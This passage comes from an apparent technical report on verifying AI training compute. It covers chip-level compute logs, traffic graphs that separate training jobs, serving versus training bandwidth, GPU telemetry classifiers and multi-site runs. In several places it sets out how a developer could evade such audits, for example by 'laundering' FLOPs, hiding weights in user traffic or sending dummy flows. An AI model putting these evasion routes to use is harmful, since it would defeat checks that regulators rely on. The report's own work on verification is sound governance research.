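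Frequent restarts could make the log very large. At the Llama 3 run's rate of more than eight interruptions a day, power-cycling all 30,000 chips each time would produce about 25 million sessions in 98 days and expand the log to about 700 megabytes. Restarting only the failed server would add fewer than 7,000 entries over the same period.

### Data from outside

A developer could try to break the chain by removing the certificate from the saved weights and loading them as ordinary training data. The new log would then start from zero, a trick that Petrie and Aarne call FLOP "laundering". To prevent this, the interlocks have to treat any data without a valid log as outside data, including data from a chip that has no interlock.

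One remedy is to require an explanation of the outside data. The interlock would log the data's hash and size, and an auditor would later confirm having inspected data with the same hash. For a collection of human writing, the auditor might check the sources of a random sample.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps that could help with this. The taps would hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and check it in a separate secure facility. If a developer has misreported a fraction *p* of the records, *k* random checks will find at least one misreported record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting that affects 0.1% of records.

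Another remedy is to delay outside data until it is no longer worth using to continue a run. An auditor or a public blockchain could confirm that a hash of the data had existed for long enough. In Petrie and Aarne's example, each workload may use up to 10^26 operations, and outside data must be three months old. They calculate that a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27. But ten workloads have only nine gaps between them, so the minimum wait is 27 months, plus the time spent computing.

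Petrie and Aarne think delaying data by a few seconds could be enough to stop a developer from combining workloads that run at the same time, because ordinary training has to average gradients at every step. The interlock could impose this delay itself if it had enough memory to hold the incoming data. The delay would barely slow groups that synchronise only once an hour.

Neither remedy works well for a model that serves users, because users can't wait three months for a reply and an auditor can't inspect every prompt. Petrie and Aarne would let in small amounts of data without an explanation or a long delay, but would log the running total. If the allowance were one gigabyte a day, smuggling in a 70-billion-weight model of 140 gigabytes would take 140 days.

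At a busy service, users might send more than that allowance, and the developer could hide weights among their messages. Cankaya and colleagues' device limits hidden messages in data leaving a data centre, but not in data entering it, because prompts and uploaded files vary too much for an auditor to predict their contents.

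## Can traffic show whether chips run one large job or many small ones?

Traffic records can usually separate ordinary training jobs on a shared cluster, because chips training different models rarely need to exchange data. The best published evidence comes from LLMPrism, a system Jiang and colleagues built to diagnose slow jobs on Huawei's platform. But even when the records are accurate, a group of communicating chips may not match what a regulator would count as one training run.

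### How LLMPrism finds jobs

LLMPrism applies union-find to one minute of switch records and merges groups that cover the same servers. It sets no minimum size, so a single flow between two GPUs puts them in the same job. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that a training step typically takes about 30 seconds on Alibaba's cloud, so one minute usually covers at least one full step.

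LLMPrism also works out what each link between servers is for. In pipeline parallelism, a chip sends the next stage a block of the same size for every piece of the batch. In data parallelism, the chips exchange a much larger volume at the end of each step, and the software splits it into flows of several sizes. LLMPrism uses these differences as follows:

1. For each pair of GPUs, it measures the time between successive flows. Gaps between training steps are much longer than gaps within a step, so a statistical test for sudden changes can find where each step begins.
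2. It counts how many different flow sizes the pair used in each step.
3. It takes the most common count across all the steps. If that count is one, it labels the link as pipeline traffic, and otherwise as data-parallel traffic.
4. It joins all the data-parallel links into groups. If a link labelled as pipeline traffic connects two GPUs in the same group, it changes the label to data-parallel.

The last step works because gradient averaging involves a whole group. If GPU 1 averages gradients with GPU 2, and GPU 2 with GPU 3, then all three hold the same part of the model. A pipeline link connects GPUs that hold different parts, so those GPUs can't be in the same averaging group.

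Jiang and colleagues tested the labels on five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, for which they had the true settings. Without the correction in step 4, LLMPrism labelled 96.00% of links correctly from one minute of traffic and 99.61% from ten minutes. With the correction, it labelled all of them correctly, even from one minute. All the mistakes it corrected were data-parallel links mislabelled as pipeline links. The opposite mistake would be harder to fix, because one false data-parallel link would join two averaging groups and spread the error to other links.

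An auditor could use these labels to count the copies of the model being trained. In the earlier run on 1,024 chips, each averaging group would contain 32 chips, which shows that the run trained 32 copies. The labels could also help explain a suspicious line between two large groups. If the groups were averaging gradients, traffic between them would recur in every step, unlike traffic from a one-off network test.

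### What the tests leave open

The customers in these tests were internal users who were not trying to hide anything. LLMPrism assumes that GPUs communicate only with others in the same job, so a developer who knew the method could make two jobs look like one by sending meaningless data between them. The developer could also disguise pipeline transfers by varying their size.

The sample was also small. Jiang and colleagues checked the job boundaries only on the 2,880-GPU cluster, where LLMPrism had found 19 jobs. Even if those jobs were a random sample, getting all 19 right would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence. The researchers could not check the jobs of outside customers, who keep their settings private.

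LLMPrism also relies on the platform's own list of which GPU is in which server. An auditor would need a trustworthy version of that list, or NVLink records to replace it.

Two jobs that share exactly the same servers would appear as one, but this is unlikely to matter for the largest runs. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, each with at least 128 GPUs. The jobs requested GPUs in multiples of eight, so no two large jobs shared an eight-GPU server. Smaller jobs are more likely to share servers. On Alibaba's cloud, each server has eight NICs, but about 17% of containers (isolated software environments for customers' jobs) use fewer than eight.

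The requirement for an exact match can also split a single job. Suppose servers A, B and C train one model, and the switches miss all the traffic of one chip in C. Seven of the eight groups still cover all three servers and merge into a group of 21 chips. The eighth covers only A and B, so LLMPrism would report a second job with two chips, and the missed chip in C would appear to be working alone.

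### Evidence from other companies

SkeletonHunter, Alibaba's system for finding network faults, gives independent evidence that traffic reveals how a job is organised. It runs on a cloud with more than 40,000 GPUs, whose customers don't disclose how they divide their models among chips. To avoid testing every possible path, it must infer which pairs of NICs in a job exchange data.

SkeletonHunter measures each NIC's total traffic once a second, rather than using records of who sent data to whom as LLMPrism does. Chips that hold the same part of the model in different copies do the same work at the same time, so their bursts of traffic match. SkeletonHunter groups NICs with the same rhythm of bursts, assuming that all groups are about the same size and that no group contains two NICs from one server. It then uses small delays between bursts to put the pipeline stages in order.

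This evidence doesn't show that traffic can identify the jobs themselves, because Alibaba's control software already lists the containers in each one. Two unrelated jobs with the same software and settings could also have similar traffic rhythms without exchanging any data. Liu and colleagues report that SkeletonHunter detects network failures with 98.2% precision, but that figure doesn't measure how often it infers the right groups. They also warn that it can fail when customers are debugging or use new ways of dividing a model.

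Totals for a whole switch are even less useful. In *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, the switch counters measured all traffic in one section of the network. A second job on six servers in that section inflated the readings, so the researchers couldn't attribute the traffic to either job. An auditor needs records that identify both ends of each flow.

Software on the servers can supply group membership more directly. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) describes a system that matches traffic to jobs by combining logs from a customised version of NCCL with flow records from the switches. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes similar logging added to NCCL at ByteDance. For each network flow, the log includes the GPU, its IP address and an identifier for the group of processes exchanging data. An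 auditor could read the groups straight from this log, but whoever runs the job can change the library that writes it. Switch records would provide a check, because they would still include a flow missing from the library's log.

### How few pairs exchange data

These methods work partly because most pairs of chips in a training run never communicate. Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues (2023), in *Rail-only*, calculated the traffic for several GPT models on up to 3,072 GPUs and found that over 99% of pairs would exchange no data. *ChipLight* (2026), a proposal for new training hardware, also describes traffic concentrated on a few links between neighbours.

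This matches observations of real jobs. In a 512-GPU job on Alibaba's cloud, each GPU's NIC could plausibly have communicated with 64 others, but it exchanged data with only nine. The job had eight copies of the model and eight pipeline stages, so the nine were probably the GPU's counterparts in the seven other copies and its two neighbours in the pipeline.

*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the traffic between every pair of 64 GPUs used to train a 39-billion-weight model with two different settings. The settings determined which pairs communicated. Li and colleagues could predict those pairs without running the model, and could calculate how much data each pair would exchange. An auditor could therefore ask a developer for its settings, predict the communication graph, and compare it with the records.

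The volume of traffic alone would not reveal the size of the run. When *d* copies of a model average their gradients in a ring, each copy sends 2(*d* − 1)/*d* times the size of its gradients. For a 70-billion-weight model, that is 245 gigabytes per step with eight copies and 271 with 32. The second run has four times as many chips, but each copy sends only 11% more data.

Telling one large job from several small ones can depend on a few pairs of chips in the graph. The earlier run on 1,024 chips has 5,376 pairs that exchange data: 3,584 inside servers, 768 between pipeline stages and 1,024 between copies of the model. If the developer had instead trained two models on 512 chips each, there would also be 5,376 pairs. The only difference is that in the single run, 64 of the pairs connect one half of the chips to the other. An auditor with the complete graph can find these pairs easily, but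 one with only a sample of the chips' records could miss them.

The lines also differ greatly in how much data they carry. Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi (2026), in *MonkeyTree*, give these totals for one training step on 128 GPUs:

| Traffic | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, inside servers | 35.8 TB | 68.8 TB |
| Data parallelism, between servers | 840 GB | 2.1 TB |
| Pipeline parallelism, between servers | 48 GB | 72 GB |

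The paper reports in its text that Llama's data-parallel traffic is 7.5 times its pipeline traffic, but the totals give a ratio of 17.5. With either ratio, an auditor who set the byte threshold too high would miss the pipeline links before the data-parallel ones.

### Models with experts

Expert parallelism makes the traffic less predictable, because each token's route depends on the text. *MixNet* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a production data centre where 128 GPUs were training Mixtral 8×7B, a model with eight experts per layer. The amount of data sent to each expert changed from step to step, but the exchanges stayed within one pipeline stage.

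The changing amounts of expert traffic shouldn't prevent an auditor from finding the job, because the chips still communicate only with others in the same run. But LLMPrism could mislabel this traffic, because its only labels are data-parallel and pipeline. It would probably label expert traffic as data-parallel, because expert traffic comes in many sizes.

A poorly chosen threshold could cause a more serious error. The 128-GPU job in this run had four pipeline stages of 32 GPUs each, and Liao and colleagues report that pipeline and data-parallel traffic made up less than 6% of the total. If the auditor's threshold removed the pipeline links, the job would look like four 32-GPU jobs.

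Some mixture-of-experts models produce much denser graphs. Wang and colleagues calculated that if a model had 128 experts, each on its own GPU, and tokens were evenly distributed among them, every GPU would exchange data with every other. Such a job would be easier to identify, because even if many records were missing, the remaining ones would still connect its GPUs.

### What counts as one run

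A rule like the 10^26-operation threshold concerns the contributing set. The communicating group often matches it, but five common situations can separate the two.

### Searches for the best settings

Developers often run a hyperparameter search, in which they train many small versions of a model with different settings, such as the size of each weight update, and keep the best one. The trials don't average gradients with one another, so the graph shows a separate group of chips for each.

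This answer is right if the rule counts only the operations used to train the chosen model. If the rule also counts the experiments behind it, the auditor would have to add up the operations from all the trials, and the graph wouldn't show which trials belong together. A search with 64 trials on 128 chips each uses 8,192 chips, but it could look the same as unrelated jobs from 64 customers. Similar traffic rhythms might suggest a search, although the customer's account records would be better evidence.

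Trials that fit on one GPU produce no traffic between chips. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that most jobs on the GPU cluster it studied used a single GPU, and that parallel jobs took up only 26% of the allocated GPU time. It presumes that parallel jobs take up a much larger share on clusters dedicated to AI.

In a variant called population-based training, weak trials discard their own weights and continue from a copy of a stronger trial's. The final model may therefore depend on work from several groups. For a model with seven billion weights, a copy is 14 gigabytes, or about 0.1 gigabytes per chip if 128 chips share the transfer. That is below both earlier thresholds for a pair of chips, one gigabyte a minute and ten gigabytes a day. An auditor who added up the traffic between groups could find the copy, but would still have to leave out any trials that contributed nothing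 to the final model.

### Shared storage and services

A regulator would count jobs as separate runs even if they read data from the same storage system. The graph shows them as separate if it leaves out the storage servers. In the ByteDance cluster that Lin and colleagues studied, each server has a separate NIC for storage and management, so an auditor could easily leave out the storage servers by ignoring those NICs.

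But one job could save its weights to storage and another could load them, so the second job would continue the first. The amount and direction of the traffic could reveal this. Training data mostly flows from storage to the chips, whereas saving a model sends data from the chips to storage. A saved 70-billion-weight model, including the other values needed to resume training, can take up about 1.1 terabytes. If one group of chips wrote that much data and another later read the same amount, the auditor would have reason to ask for the file's hash.

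A shared service that runs on accelerators is harder to leave out. Suppose two training jobs send text to the same "judge" model, which scores the quality of their answers. The judge's chips exchange data with both jobs, so without a byte threshold, union-find would combine all three groups, although a regulator would count two models. Text and scores use very little bandwidth, so a threshold would normally separate the jobs again, but it would also remove the judge from both. If the rule counts the judge's work, the auditor would need other records to divide it between the two models.

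### Models trained apart and merged later

Developers can train several models from the same starting weights, each on different data, and then average their weights into one model. Suppose four groups of 7,500 chips each perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations and the developer merges the four models. The final model depends on about 10^26 operations, but the graph shows four groups that never communicated.

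The merge leaves little evidence. For a 70-billion-weight model, the four sets of weights total 560 gigabytes, which one server could load from storage and average in minutes. That server would appear in the graph as a small, separate job. This is the clearest case of a communicating group not matching a regulated run, because even complete and accurate peer records would lead to the wrong answer. The travelling log described by Petrie and Aarne would lead to the right one if the saved weights kept their certificates.

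Merging the groups' weights once, at the end of training, may not produce as good a model as averaging them constantly. If the groups merged their weights repeatedly during training, a form of low-communication training, they would send more traffic to each other than a single merge requires.

### Chips replaced during a run

A run that replaces failed chips is still one run for a regulator. The graph for any hour when the run is active also shows one group. If a run on 30,000 chips replaces four a day for 98 days, 30,392 different chips contribute to the model, although no more than 30,000 work at once. The auditor would need to add up the hours that each chip worked, because multiplying 30,392 by 98 days would overstate the amount of computing.

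Interruptions make it harder to follow the group over time. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), stopping a job, finding the fault and resuming can take from several hours to days. If the job resumes on mostly the same servers, the auditor can match the two groups by their members. If it moves to entirely different servers, it looks in the graph like one job ending and another beginning, linked only by the saved weights.

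Some operators may soon move jobs between servers even when nothing has failed. Zabreyko and colleagues propose this as a way to reduce network congestion. In their five-server test, moving part of a job took about nine seconds, not counting lost training time. The old server sends its part of the model directly to the new one over the network, so a peer record of the transfer would show that the same job had moved.

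On a shared cloud, even hourly graphs could join unrelated jobs. Over half of the containers on Alibaba's cloud last less than an hour, so several customers might use the same GPUs within a single hour.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers may use one group of chips to generate the answers and another to update the weights. After one or more updates, the training group sends the new weights to the generating group.

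Suppose 1,024 chips train the 70-billion-weight model while another 1,024 generate answers, with one copy of the model on each eight-chip server. The copies don't need to communicate with one another. In a minute without a weight transfer, a graph that leaves out small exchanges of text would show the training group and 128 separate servers, or 129 groups in total.

During an update, each generating server receives 140 gigabytes, or 17.5 gigabytes per chip. If updates happen every five minutes and each chip gets its share from one other chip, the average is 3.5 gigabytes a minute. That exceeds the earlier threshold of one gigabyte a minute, so a graph covering several updates would show one group of 2,048. With hourly updates, the average falls to about 0.3 gigabytes a minute, but the daily total of 420 gigabytes would still exceed the daily threshold of ten gigabytes.

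The servers send back far less data than they receive. If the 128 servers together generate 100 million tokens between updates and send eight bytes for each, enough for the token and its probability, they send 0.8 gigabytes and receive about 18 terabytes of weights. Peer records list sent and received bytes separately, so an auditor could use this imbalance to distinguish reinforcement learning from gradient averaging, in which chips send and receive similar amounts.

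Whether all 2,048 chips count as one run depends on the rule. If it counts all the computing that shaped the weights, the run includes the generating chips, because the model learns from their answers. If it counts only the operations that calculate weight updates, the run has 1,024 chips. The rule would have to state whether generation counts, because the traffic can't settle this.

The developer could also send the new weights through storage, which would remove the direct link between the groups. The generating servers would then look much like servers answering users' questions, and the developer could describe them that way.

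## Can traffic separate a training run from copies of a model serving users?

A developer who has to account for 30,000 chips could claim that all of them are answering users' questions. Companies serve many users by running many copies of a model, and each copy can answer a question without data from the others. The copies should therefore appear in a communication graph as hundreds or thousands of small groups of chips, whereas a training run would join the same chips into one large group. This test works only if serving systems send little data between copies, but many current systems send a lot.

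### The expected gap

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project supervised at MIRI, examined whether a cap on bandwidth between servers could prevent training and still allow serving. They began with an estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes each, its gradients total 1.342 terabytes per training step, and every copy of the model has to both send and receive that amount. With one step every ten seconds, the traffic is:

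(2 × 1.342 × 10^12) / 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second

A group of chips serving users only has to receive questions and send answers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume 72 GPUs, 10,000 tokens per second for each GPU, and two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second, or 1.4 MB/s

Training would therefore need nearly 200,000 times as much bandwidth. The estimate is rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap. For example, averaging the gradients in a ring would almost double the training figure, and a 30-second training step would cut it to a third.

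Published figures also support the assumed serving speed. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* reports 22,476 tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek-R1 when the system only reads prompts, and 3,072 when it also writes long answers. For an AMD chip, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on MI355X* reports 8,175 at peak and 1,608 when each user gets a comfortable speed. Even the highest of these figures raises the serving estimate only to 3.2 MB/s.

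### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin then measured the traffic between two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, over a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. For training, they fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights and a small mixture-of-experts model. They split the weights across all four GPUs, so the servers had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step. Traffic between the servers averaged 1 to 3 GB/s.

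In the serving tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answering written questions averaged about 10 kB/s of traffic. An image generator that received one request every two seconds produced peaks of 700 kB/s. A video generator sent less than the image generator, because each five-second clip took much longer to compute.

The proposed threshold is 1 MB/s between servers, with an alert if the total exceeds 2 gigabytes in an hour. If the operator also enforced 1 MB/s as a hard limit, exchanging gradients once for the eight-billion-weight model (16 gigabytes) would take more than four hours.

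That threshold is specific to their small cluster. The image generator came within 30% of it, and their estimate for 72 GPUs serving text exceeds it. A usable threshold would have to rise with the number of chips behind the link. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests a stricter threshold of about 100 kB/s for systems that output only text. At two bytes per token, that would be enough for about 31 GPUs, using SemiAnalysis's rate of 1,608 tokens per second per GPU.

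Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to train below their threshold with DiLoCo, the low-communication method. Synchronising the two servers only once every 500 steps cut the total traffic between them from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still flagged the run, because each synchronisation caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s. They tested one basic version of the method and leave open whether a dangerous run could manage with much less traffic. They also did not test LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and so has far fewer gradients to exchange.

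The monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, which is too slow to show individual bursts. *SAKURAONE* describes the same problem at a larger scale, where readings every 60 seconds smoothed out bursts of less than a second and may have understated the peaks. Peer records would avoid this problem because they would contain byte totals, which include all traffic sent between readings.

A more serious weakness is that the monitor was ordinary software running on the prover's own servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially easy to deceive and would want hardware-based attestation for any stronger use. They cite a prototype Amodo developed at the same time, which uses programmable network cards to enforce bandwidth limits one tray of chips at a time.

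### Models that span many servers

The language model in the serving test fit on one server, so the 10 kB/s could include questions and answers but not the traffic servers exchange when a model is split across them. The largest models in commercial use often need several servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that one copy may use dozens or even a few hundred chips, and that their test did not cover such cases.

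Expert parallelism causes most of the traffic inside such a copy. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give the amounts for DeepSeek's own model. In each layer, the chips send a token to nine experts at one byte per value and collect the results at two bytes per value. A token has about 7,000 values and passes through 61 layers:

(1 + 2) × 9 × 7,000 × 61 ≈ 11.5 million bytes per token

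The same token takes up about two bytes as text. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a serving system with 12 servers of eight H100s each, in which a server can generate 22,300 tokens per second. At that rate, its chips would send up to 257 GB/s. The traffic leaving the server would be lower, because some of the experts are on the server's own chips.

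Other evidence suggests that this traffic can fill a network. Zhao and colleagues calculate the maximum speed of such a system by assuming that each GPU's 400 Gbit/s NIC is always busy. *Communicate the Change* (2026) reports that network bandwidth limits the exchanges between experts whenever the system reads prompts, and that when it generates answers with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, bandwidth becomes the limit at about 256 simultaneous requests per GPU.

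High bandwidth between servers is therefore not a sign of training. Expert parallelism across servers doesn't distinguish training from serving either, because DeepSeek also used it in training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training run on 2,048 GPUs, with each set of experts spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers.

But expert traffic does not connect one copy of the model to another. If a developer served users from 30,000 chips in separate systems of 96, an auditor would find about 312 groups. These groups would be larger than the eight-chip groups of single-server copies, but still much smaller than a training run.

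### Caches that move between servers

A second feature of production serving does connect the groups. To answer a question, a model first reads the whole prompt (prefill) and then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). During prefill, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic and decode needs fast memory, so operators often run them on different servers. *ARK* (2026) describes this separation as common practice, and Zhao and colleagues confirm that DeepSeek uses it in production.

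The prefill server has to send the cache to the decode server. Zhao and colleagues give the cache's size as about 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B. At two bytes per token of text, the cache is about 35,000 times as large as the text for DeepSeek-V3 and 258,000 times as large for Llama. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate a ratio of the same order of magnitude.

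*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, has the most direct measurements. The researchers timed prefill on servers with eight H200s and divided the size of the cache by the time taken. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, a server running MiniMax-M2.5 produced about 60 Gbit/s (7.5 GB/s) of cache data, and one running Qwen3-235B produced 33 Gbit/s. Among newer models that keep a full cache for only a few of their layers, the lowest rate was 2.6 Gbit/s, for Ring-2.5-1T.

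The LMSYS system serves nearly the same model as the one in the original estimate. One of its servers can process 52,300 prompt tokens per second, so at 70 kilobytes per token it would have to send about 3.7 GB/s of cache data to the decode servers. If a copy of the model in training takes up 72 GPUs and sends 1.342 terabytes every ten seconds, each group of eight GPUs sends about 15 GB/s. This is about four times the cache traffic from one server, down from about 100,000 times. If the copy were spread over 256 GPUs, each group of eight would send 4.2 GB/s, hardly more than the cache traffic.

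| Traffic sent by eight chips | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| Text only, at 10,000 tokens per second per GPU | 0.00016 GB/s |
| Cache, Ring-2.5-1T | 0.3 GB/s |
| Cache, DeepSeek at LMSYS's rate | 3.7 GB/s |
| Cache, MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.5 GB/s |
| Gradients, 671-billion-weight model on 72 GPUs | 15 GB/s |
| Expert traffic, DeepSeek at LMSYS's rate | Up to 257 GB/s |

Only the Ring and MiniMax figures come directly from published measurements of cache production. The others combine measured or assumed speeds with known data sizes, and the hardware differs between rows. But the rate in every row except the first is hundreds of times the 1 MB/s threshold, so limiting traffic between individual servers to 1 MB/s would stop many production systems from working.

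Newer models have smaller caches, but this may not restore the gap, because their designers also use the smaller caches to spread serving more widely. In a case study, *Prefill-as-a-Service* pairs 32 H200s for long prompts with a separate cluster of 64 less powerful GPUs, joined by an ordinary network of about 100 Gbit/s. The researchers calculate that the first cluster would send the second an average of 13 Gbit/s, or 1.6 GB/s. The same design could link serving clusters in different data centres.

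### Agents and long conversations

Systems that work on a task over many turns, such as coding assistants, send even more cache data. Wu, Chen and colleagues studied such tasks at DeepSeek in *DualPath* (2026). In their longest set of tasks, the model averaged 157 turns. Each turn added about 429 tokens to a context of about 32,700, so the system could reuse almost 99% of the cache. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 kilobytes per token, the cache for one turn is about 2.3 gigabytes, while the new text is less than one kilobyte.

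Between turns, the system keeps the cache in storage. Wu and colleagues found that loading it saturated the storage connections of the prefill servers, which run at up to 400 Gbit/s per server. They fixed this by loading part of the cache through the decode servers, which pass it to the prefill servers over the network that the GPUs use for their other exchanges. An auditor who left out the storage network, as suggested earlier for shared training data, would still record the transfers from decode to prefill servers.

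### One serving system can look like one cluster

The effect on the graph depends on which servers exchange caches. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), DeepSeek and Moonshot's Mooncake system send the full cache on every turn to a decode server chosen by current load. Over time, each prefill or decode server exchanges data with many servers of the other type.

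The servers in such a system would soon form one connected component. Suppose a pool has 500 prefill servers and 500 decode servers, and the scheduler pairs them effectively at random. After about 5,000 transfers, there would be a 95% chance that all 1,000 servers were connected. In the Moonshot case study, each prefill server handles about 0.4 long prompts per second, so the pool would reach 5,000 transfers in about 25 seconds. An auditor who built a graph from one minute of records would find a single group of 8,000 chips, although none of them was training a model.

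A byte threshold would help only with some models. A 32,000-token prompt for Llama 3.1 405B produces a 16.5-gigabyte cache, or about 2 gigabytes per chip if eight chips share the transfer. That exceeds the earlier threshold of one gigabyte a minute for a pair of chips. For DeepSeek-V3, each chip's share is only about 0.3 gigabytes, so the threshold would remove most of these lines. But adding up the traffic between groups, as suggested earlier to detect thinly spread gradients, would join the DeepSeek servers again.

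A large connected component is therefore not enough to show that a training run took place. But if accurate and complete records show only small, separate groups, the chips weren't averaging gradients across the whole hall during that period.

### Drawing the boundary around a whole serving unit

The gap reappears if the auditor measures traffic at a different boundary. An operator could divide the pool into fixed units, each with its own prefill servers, decode servers and cache storage. Expert traffic and caches would stay inside the unit, and only text would regularly cross its boundary. For a unit of 96 GPUs that each handle 10,000 tokens per second, this text would amount to about 1.9 MB/s. If the unit instead held one copy of the 671-billion-weight model in training, it would send 134 GB/s of gradients to other copies, about 70,000 times as much.

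This applies the idea of the fixed set, but places the limit around a group large enough to serve a current model. The operator would lose some flexibility, because a busy unit couldn't borrow decode servers from an idle one. The operator would also have to send each conversation back to the same unit or move its cache across the boundary. Some systems already try to keep a conversation on one decode server. In a simulated replay of such a system, *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* found that the cache was missing from the server's memory on 7.6% of turns. Storage inside the unit could supply those caches.

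Larger units make serving easier but allow more training inside the boundary. With 96 H100s running at 40% of their peak rate, a developer could perform about 3.3 × 10^21 operations a day, so a run of 10^24 operations would take about ten months. A run of that size would matter under MIRI's draft treaty, but reaching the 10^26 operations in the US order would take more than 80 years.

Loading a model also exceeds any limit designed for text. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, traffic rose above 1 MB/s when the servers loaded the weights. At that rate, a 671-billion-weight model stored at one byte per weight would take almost eight days to load. They suggest allowing rare bursts, or having a server that the verifier trusts check the weights before passing them on. Weights also move in only one direction, unlike gradients, which could help distinguish loading from training, but not from the repeated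 weight transfers in reinforcement learning.

### Patterns that could identify serving

If an operator doesn't want fixed units, an auditor could look for differences in traffic patterns instead. In gradient averaging, the same chips exchange the same amount of data in every step. Cache transfers vary in size with the length of users' prompts and in number with demand. Direction is a weaker clue, because caches usually move from prefill to decode servers, but in Wu and colleagues' design they also move the other way.

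A stronger test would compare the peer records with the serving software's own logs. *ARK* notes that the destination, size and starting time of a cache transfer are fixed once prefill ends. If the log lists a DeepSeek-V3 prompt with 10,000 new tokens, the records should contain a transfer of about 0.7 gigabytes at that time. Any traffic that doesn't match a logged request would need another explanation.

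Some operators already separate the kinds of traffic. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a system that moves caches over a different network from the one used for decoding. Wu and colleagues send caches over the same InfiniBand network as other traffic, but on a low-priority channel. A record could include the network or channel of each exchange, although the operator chooses which traffic to put on each.

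These tests are still unproven. Jiang and colleagues checked LLMPrism on training jobs, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't include separate prefill and decode servers. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether peer records from a large production service can distinguish it from training.

### Telemetry from individual chips

Another approach looks at how each chip behaves instead of which chips it communicates with. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine readings that NVIDIA's management library supplies once a second. They include power use, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and the amount of data crossing PCIe. None of the readings reveals the model, the data or the identity of another chip.

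The method relies on the extra computing that training requires. Calculating gradients takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model forward, so training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much computing as only processing them. Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, including 867 training runs and 352 runs of finished models, with the rest being other work such as scientific computing and video processing. Their classifier used 30 seconds of readings to identify whether a chip was training, and its accuracy was 98.2%.

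About 3% of the periods without training produced a false alarm. At that rate, a hall of 30,000 chips serving users would have about 900 chips wrongly labelled as training at any moment. An auditor could reduce these errors by combining readings over hours and across chips, but this would help less if a particular kind of work caused them, because the same chips would then produce false alarms repeatedly.

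Accuracy also fell when the developer tried to disguise training, to between 43% and 87% for the most difficult disguises that were new to the classifier. Detection was much better when training used several GPUs at once, at 99.6% or more, but the largest test machines had only eight. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the operator can't alter the readings. Like peer records, the readings would need protected hardware to take and sign them and to run approved monitoring software.

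Even a perfect classifier, like a usage meter, couldn't tell one large run from four smaller ones. Peer records can show that 8,000 chips exchanged data, but not what the chips were doing. Combining peer records with a classifier could resolve the example of the shared serving pool, because the records would join its 8,000 chips into one group and the classifier would use telemetry to label most of them as serving.

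## What happens when a run is spread over several data centres?

A developer can split a training run between data centres in two ways. The sites can share a very fast link and average their gradients at every step, as if they were one cluster. Or they can train separately for long periods and synchronise occasionally, which needs no special link. The sites exchange data in both cases, but when data crosses between sites, a chip's record may list network equipment instead of the chip at the other site.

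### Sites that train in step

In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked a new data centre in Atlanta with one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft calls the design Fairwater. A dedicated fibre network, the AI WAN (wide-area network), connects the sites. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job", and the company claims the sites can work together on "nearly real-time" training.

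Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives a bandwidth of 800 Gbit/s for connections between GPUs within a site, but none for the link between Atlanta and Wisconsin. The nearest figure comes from a 2025 speech by Scott Guthrie, a Microsoft executive, whom Lockwood quotes in *multicluster training* as saying that the AI WAN supports up to 400 terabits per second (Tbit/s). This is probably the capacity of the whole network rather than one route.

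A network like this could carry the gradients of a very large model. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion weights. At two bytes each, the gradients total 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 terabits. If each site first averages its own gradients and a step takes ten seconds, each has to send the other:

16 Tbit / 10 s = 1.6 Tbit/s

That is 0.4% of 400 Tbit/s. The link may need to be faster than this average, because the chips can't update the weights until the exchange has finished. To finish the exchange in one second, the sites would need 16 Tbit/s.

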